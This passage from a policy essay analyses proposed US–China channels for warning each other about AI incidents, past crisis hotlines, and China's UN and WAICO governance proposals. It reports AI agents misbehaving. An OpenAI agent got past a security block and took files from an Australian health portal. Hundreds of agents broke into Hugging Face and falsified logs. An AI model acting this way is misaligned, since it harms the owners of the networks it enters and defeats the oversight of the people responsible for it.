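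A warning has to pass through several parties before it reaches the other government. Paul Triolo thinks both countries need domestic reporting rules, and he told VOA that they would also have to agree on a threshold for a warning. The table shows the whole route.

| Step | In the United States | In China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer notices the event | Companies monitor their own agents | Companies monitor their own services, but not copies of open models that others run | A shared standard for what to record, and for how long |
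| The developer reports it | California's SB 53 covers the gravest incidents | Cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 make network operators report attacks and failures, some within an hour | In both countries, a clear duty to report harm that a company's AI does abroad |
| An authority judges how serious it is | Washington has proposed alerts for national security threats | Beijing has published no threshold | A threshold that both accept |
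| An office warns the other side | Bessent leads the talks | He Lifeng leads the talks | A named office with staff on duty |
| The other side answers | No public commitment | No public commitment | A deadline, and a list of what an answer must contain |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information, as of 17 November, about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese rules require faster reporting than the Californian law, which normally allows 15 days, but they are mainly meant to inform the authorities about attacks on networks in China. A Chinese company whose agent damaged an American network might reasonably conclude that the rules did not apply.

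Specialists disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose American companies detect 200 unauthorised entries into Chinese sites in a year, most of them harmless. Triolo's trigger would produce about four warnings a week, and officials might stop reading them. Chan's might produce one every few years, so the staff would have no practice when an emergency came. The governments could avoid both problems if engineers exchanged routine reports and sent only the serious cases to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants anything that affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure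 to reach the two leaders quickly.

Some incidents would not clearly belong to the AI channel. The Chinese programme relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the chatbot's claim just in time. If the ship had been Chinese, the case would have closely resembled the Yinhe incident of 1993, and officials would have had to decide whether to use the AI channel or the military one. The sensible rule would be to use whichever channel gets a response first and inform the other afterwards.

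### An agent in a government system

An incident in Australia is the best model for a test case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security control blocked it. According to China Central Television, the agent found a way into the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August, when it reviewed its records, and told the Australian government by email on 10 September. It apologised publicly on 28 September. The broadcaster had an obvious interest in reporting an embarrassing story about an American company, but the Australian government has also said that an OpenAI agent breached the portal.

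Suppose that an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese health ministry on 10 June, and that the company discovered it on 10 August. If a law gave the company 15 days to report and an American office took three more days to judge the case, Beijing would hear on 28 August, 79 days after the intrusion. Without any channel, if the company told Beijing on the date that OpenAI told Australia, Beijing would hear after 92 days. Better monitoring inside the company would help more than a faster hotline, because the company would have been unaware of the intrusion for the first 61 days.

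China might well notice the intrusion first. Its analysts would see someone inside a government network, working from an American data centre and trying to change files, which can look like the first step of sabotage. The channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as warnings, and the American office would need the power to demand the company's records within hours. Its first reply could be short, naming the company that owned the agent, confirming that the company had shut it down, and listing the network addresses it had used.

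Chinese analysts could compare those addresses and times with their own records. A match would show that the Americans had identified the right agent, but not that the agent had acted without orders. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche raised this difficulty in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He thinks a hotline could be "a step in the right direction", but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

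The company's records may also be wrong. VOA notes that the nearly 700 agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If something similar happened in China, American officials could pass on a false account in good faith, and Beijing would later conclude that they had lied. In an early answer, the officials should say which facts they have checked and which come only from the company. Records that the agent cannot alter would be even more useful.

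The reverse case would be harder because anyone can run one of China's open models as an agent on their own computers. If such an agent entered an American hospital network, its Chinese developer would have no records and might learn about the attack from the news. Beijing could truthfully say that it knew nothing, but that would do little to reassure Washington. The person or cloud company running the agent would have to report the incident, and they may be in a third country.

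### The record of crisis lines

The United States and China have had crisis lines for decades, but they have often failed when tension was high. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. A presidential hotline and a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea already existed, but American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could speak for their government.

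In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon had been used for spying, while Beijing called it a civilian airship that had blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

The telephones worked in both 2001 and 2023. Communication probably failed in 2001 because nobody below the top of the party could say anything important until the leadership had decided on a position. In 2023 Beijing refused to talk as a protest. An AI channel could suffer from either problem, though the first might be easier to solve because the leaders could authorise a technical office in advance to confirm basic facts.

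Politics has also interrupted regular military talks. China suspended meetings under the 1998 agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. No meetings therefore took place during the balloon crisis. The two militaries have since met twice a year. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes the latest meeting, which overlapped with the Shenzhen summit, and a separate one on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that the two sides need to keep refining their rules to stop a miscalculation from escalating. The meetings help them do this in calm periods, but give little indication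 of who will answer in the next crisis.

### Why Beijing distrusts safer crises

China also has a strategic reason for its reluctance. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China, while Chinese forces rarely operate near the American mainland. A crisis line makes these missions less dangerous, which most benefits the country that chooses to run them. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said the best way to prevent accidents was for countries not to send warships and aircraft close to each other's territory.

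Some illustrative numbers show when the objection holds. Suppose the United States flies 100 missions a year near China, each with a 1 per cent chance of a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. On average, that means one collision a year and a fight every ten years. If a hotline halves the chance that a collision leads to fighting, the average falls to one fight every twenty years. But if Washington feels safer and doubles its flights, the risk of fighting returns to its original level, and China faces twice as many flights and collisions.

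If the flights increased by only a fifth, a fight would still be likely only about once every seventeen years, and both countries would be safer than before. A large increase seems unlikely, because the American military probably decides how often to fly based on what it wants to learn and which freedoms of navigation it wants to assert. American officials also blame Chinese pilots for flying dangerously close when they intercept American aircraft, and a hotline would make those close interceptions less risky for China as well. The Chinese objection is therefore weak as a claim about the overall danger of war, though stronger as a complaint about missions that Beijing thinks should not happen at all.

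Surveillance flights come close to China on purpose, but nobody wants an AI accident. An agent that escapes from a test only causes trouble for its developer. Warning the other government about the escape does not help either side do something the other opposes, so Beijing has less reason to refuse an AI incident channel.

The objection is still partly right. Developers gain from testing powerful agents quickly, even if they do not gain from the resulting accidents, and they might take less care if governments could easily explain those accidents away. The effect would probably be small, since developers would still face their own regulators and customers. The governments could limit it further by agreeing that a warning does not excuse a developer from paying for the damage.

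Beijing might also think that the United States would need more forgiveness than China. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American agents, and American companies have far more computing power to run them. A Chinese official could see the channel as a way for Washington to apologise for American products, much as the hotline looked like a way to excuse American flights. But Chinese companies are also building more autonomous systems, and an unexplained incident could hurt China just as badly.

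The most serious difficulty is that an attacker could call a deliberate attack an accident. Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim may not be able to tell which has occurred for weeks. An intelligence service could send an AI agent into a rival's power grid, and if the rival noticed, its government could use the channel to blame a careless company. The excuse would become less believable each time, especially if the government had to name the company and hand over records. Even so, each side has to check the claims in the other's first message.

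### What specialists expect

American specialists mostly expect little from the dialogue but think it worth having. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump is freer to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead.

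Chinese specialists discuss American motives more than the channel. Cui Fan, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expects no substantive change from summits and warns against "excessive illusions". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University takes a more practical view, telling Global Times that the presidents have already reached agreement on a range of issues and that their working teams should now carry it out.

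Cui is probably right about Washington's aim, but that is not necessarily a reason to oppose the channel. A warning that an AI agent has entered a hospital network would not preserve either country's lead, and China would want to receive it whatever it thought of American chip policy. The exchange on testing is more sensitive because it would disclose more.

Other governments may also want such arrangements. After Xi met the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 20 November, China and Australia agreed to set up an AI dialogue, according to United Daily News. An American AI agent had entered an Australian health portal five months earlier, so Australia has good reason to want direct contact with both AI powers. An agent built in one country may run in a second and cause damage in a third, so a line between Beijing and Washington alone would not cover every case.

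Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If American officials passed Chinese incident reports to those who enforce the chip rules, for example, Beijing would soon stop sending them. The channel is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. If China walked out when the trade truce ends in January, it might stop answering AI warnings as well. A separate technical office, with standing permission from both leaders to keep answering, would give the channel a better chance of staying in use than the military lines have had.

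## The United Nations and China's own proposals for AI governance

China discusses AI with the United States in a bilateral dialogue, but its public position is that the United Nations, where 193 countries have a vote, should set the rules. In July 2026 it founded a separate body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Neither the UN nor WAICO limits the AI that any country may build.

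### What Beijing gains from a large forum

In bilateral talks, American officials can ask about China's missile silos or AI laboratories and complain if they get no answer. At the UN, China can insist on general rules, with help from countries that share some of its grievances.

Export controls are the best example. In October 2021, China and several other countries submitted a resolution on the peaceful use of technology to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It affirms every state's right to exchange technology for peaceful purposes and calls for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. China's State Council Information Office writes in its November 2025 white paper that the Assembly has since adopted the resolution twice more by an "overwhelming majority", though it gives no vote counts. The resolution cannot force the United States to sell chips, but it lets Chinese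 diplomats present American chip controls as an injustice to poorer countries, which have their own reasons to want cheaper technology.

A government can also use a large forum to delay an agreement. In the same white paper, the Chinese government calls the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament "the only appropriate forum" for a treaty on fissile material. Americans therefore have some reason to suspect that a Chinese request for UN rules on AI is meant to delay any rules.

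China cannot count on majority support in the UN General Assembly either. When the Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command in 2025, most countries wanted to go further than China would accept, and China abstained.

### The white paper of November 2025

The white paper's chapter on "emerging fields" covers outer space, cyberspace and military AI. The government wants the UN to play a "pivotal role" in all three and wants developing countries to have more say. It also argues that "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by blocs of countries do not justify sanctions.

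Its demands are strongest on space, where it wants a legally binding treaty. On cyberspace, it supports the UN's existing framework for responsible state behaviour and encourages new legal instruments when conditions permit. On military AI, it asks only for a framework "based on broad consensus", under which people would take ultimate responsibility and keep weapons under their control. It proposes no deadline, definition or means of checking compliance. China may want binding law in space mainly to restrain a stronger rival, but diplomats have also been working on space for much longer than on AI.

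The Chinese government discusses technology controls in the next chapter, on non-proliferation, although the Jamestown Foundation counts them as part of this one. The government presents access to technology as a right that should accompany non-proliferation duties, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with civilian nuclear energy. It opposes using export controls "as a tool for decoupling", but the same chapter praises China's own export control law and the new rules on dual-use goods that took effect in December 2024. Since Beijing uses export controls itself, it objects to how Washington uses them rather than to the controls in general.

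The phrase "a certain country" appears six times in the English text: three times in the survey of world security, twice on missiles and missile defence, and once on cyberattacks. As the Jamestown Foundation explains, the Chinese phrase could refer to more than one country, but the English is singular and the context fits only the United States. One passage, for example, accuses the country of building Golden Dome. The Chinese government names the United States elsewhere, including in its criticism of the plan to supply Australia with nuclear submarines, so it was not simply avoiding the name. It may have chosen the phrase to suggest that one state is out of step with all the others.

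The phrase does not appear in the passage on military AI. There the government complains about "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" without saying who created them, perhaps to keep the subject open for talks.

The two earlier papers were narrower and calmer. In 1995 the government was cautiously optimistic about the world after the Cold War and wrote mainly about weapons of mass destruction, conventional forces and its own troop cuts. By 2005 it saw arms control at a "crucial crossroads" and added sections on missiles and an arms race in space. The 2025 paper describes a system in crisis and adds cyberspace and AI. China also claims a larger role for itself. It called itself a "reliable force for peace" in 1995 and a "key promoter of international arms control" in 2025.

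All three papers include no first use, a minimum nuclear force and support for the UN. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Beijing will be assertive about rules in new fields while resisting any cap on its nuclear forces. So far that has proved right, since China agreed in Shenzhen to talk about nuclear risk but not about numbers of nuclear weapons.

### From an initiative to an organisation

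China's main proposals on AI have moved from principles towards an institution. In 2023 Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative. According to the white paper, China used this initiative and a position paper on military AI to ask all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI.

A plan to help developing countries with AI infrastructure and expertise followed a year later, according to India's World. In July 2025 the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a broader document, the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025). It describes AI as a potential "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. At the same conference Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI.

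None of these texts binds anyone, including China, but the organisation rests on a treaty. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that twenty-nine countries signed it on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

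WAICO had 38 founding members by November, about a fifth of the UN's membership. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) notes that no major Western democracy had joined. India also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. Joining does not necessarily mean siding with Beijing. The Rio Times describes Brazil's decision as a hedge, because Brazil is writing its own AI law along European lines.

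The treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the text of the decision in Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (Yicai, 2026). The Russian government accepted the treaty later that month (Vesti.ru, 2026). It is unclear whether a third country has followed. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the treaty takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two.

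### What the treaty requires

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the treaty article by article. The table sorts the main provisions by what they would do.

| Article | Content | Does it bind members? | Safety or access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, purposes | AI for all; a fair and "non-discriminatory" environment for developing it; a smaller gap between rich and poor countries; joint work on AI's risks | Only as general aims | Three aims mostly concern access, one concerns safety |
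| 3, functions | Matching buyers with suppliers; training; coordinating rules and standards; science and open-source AI; links with the UN and other bodies | It limits the organisation to civilian AI | Mostly access; standards could serve either |
| 7, decisions | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting | Yes, as a procedure | Neither |
| 9, money | Annual contributions from members | Yes | Neither |
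| 17, withdrawal | At least one year's notice | Yes | Neither |

Members therefore have to pay dues and give notice before leaving, but none of these provisions requires them to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors. The organisation covers only civilian AI, so it has no role in the military questions that take up part of the white paper.

Magliveras thinks the organisation could still produce binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. That would be a large step for a body whose listed functions are to coordinate rules and build consensus. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposes a stronger organisation than the actual treaty provides for, with authority to harmonise safety standards.

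The voting rule gives China no veto. The Council, on which every member sits, can make decisions only if two-thirds of the members attend. If all 38 signatories joined and the minimum of 26 attended a meeting, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision over China's objection. Members are unlikely to outvote China while many of them hope for Chinese technology and training. But the rule gives smaller countries more formal power over China than they have in the UN Security Council, where China can block any binding resolution.

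The phrase "non-discriminatory environment" may be the most useful to Beijing, because Chinese diplomats can now cite it against American chip controls as treaty language that dozens of governments have signed. The United States has not signed the treaty, so it has no duty to comply.

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies on civilian AI: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss policy, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Magliveras writes that neither body can make binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

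Iran's five proposals in Geneva suggest what a forum this large may spend its time on. The first three were for a regional AI academy, an investment fund and a digital free zone. Only the fourth concerned a danger, the military use of AI against civilians. Iran is not a typical UN member, but many developing countries would also put investment and training ahead of the risk that an advanced model escapes control, since few of them build such models.

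The United States and China made their own 2026 AI agreements outside both bodies. That fits Washington's dislike of global AI governance better than Beijing's stated preference for the UN. Beijing put much of its effort that year into its organisation in Shanghai.

WAICO is hard to reconcile with the white paper, in which the government rejects attempts to replace the UN as a platform for arms control. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body outside the UN system. However, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) states that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according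 to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO may become more of a caucus within the UN than a rival to it. One of its listed functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, so its members could agree on a position in Shanghai and then take it to Geneva together. They would still need other countries' votes, because 38 members are far short of a majority in the General Assembly.

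### The forums compared

| | United Nations | US–China dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over ten months from the dialogue's terms to its first two-day meeting | About four months from the leaders' agreement to talk to the announcement of an incident channel | One year from proposal to signature |
| Membership | Almost every country | The two countries that build most leading AI | 38 signatories, including China but not the United States |
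| Enforcement | Assembly resolutions only recommend; China and the United States can veto Security Council action against themselves | Each can retaliate or walk out | Dues and procedures only |
| Verification | None for AI, but international agencies have long experience of nuclear and chemical inspection | None agreed | None in the treaty |

The bilateral route is faster mainly because only two governments have to agree. The UN can be much slower than the table suggests. Seventeen years after China and Russia proposed their ban on space weapons, Beijing was still calling for negotiations. Frontier AI will change many times in a period that long.

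Reaching an agreement quickly is less useful if it doesn't last. China has broken off talks with Washington over Taiwan, but it has received international chemical inspectors since the late 1990s, through many quarrels with the United States. Expelling them would offend most of the world's governments as well as Washington. An AI agreement with an international inspectorate might be protected from such quarrels in the same way, although it would take far longer to reach.

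Which countries join an agreement matters most for open models, because a developer elsewhere could release a dangerous one even if the United States and China agreed to withhold theirs. The two governments could agree on a test for hazardous abilities within months and invite others to adopt it later. Many Chinese strategists would dislike that sequence because it resembles the 1963 test ban, though this time China would help write the terms.

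### Constraint or standing

The Israeli security studies institute INSS (2026) sees WAICO as part of a Chinese strategy to control the AI market through open models, low prices and partnerships with developing countries. It notes that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at the Shanghai conference where Xi announced WAICO. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing's AI diplomacy has turned from infrastructure and technical standards towards reshaping global norms and institutions.

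One reading of China's proposals is that China wants rules that hold the United States back. This is plausible for trade, since American companies might need separate audits to sell in Indonesia or Kenya if WAICO's members adopted technical standards that suited Chinese products. It is much less plausible for frontier AI. Nothing in the treaty would slow an American training run, and a government that wanted to constrain the United States would be unlikely to choose an organisation that the United States can ignore.

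The other reading is that Beijing wants the status of a country that writes rules, and equal treatment under them. The voting procedure and the offer of membership to states of any political system support this reading. It would also explain why Chinese officials talk so much about representation and so little about enforcement. But the equality has limits. Magliveras points out that China alone devised the organisation and has carried out the project so far, and China will also host the headquarters. Beijing also does not accept that equal treatment means equal disclosure of nuclear forces.

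China's desire for international standing explains more of the evidence than its desire for commercial influence, which explains most of the rest. The United States acts similarly when it promotes its own declaration on military AI and asks third countries to enforce its chip rules. These motives do not prevent a useful safety agreement, but they give Beijing little reason to seek one in Shanghai.

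The organisation's members might supply that reason. Many are likely to run Chinese open models in their hospitals and government offices, so they have more at stake in the safety of those models than diplomats in Geneva do. If Brazil or Malaysia asked for the safety tests on the next version of Kimi, Beijing could not easily dismiss the request as an American trap.
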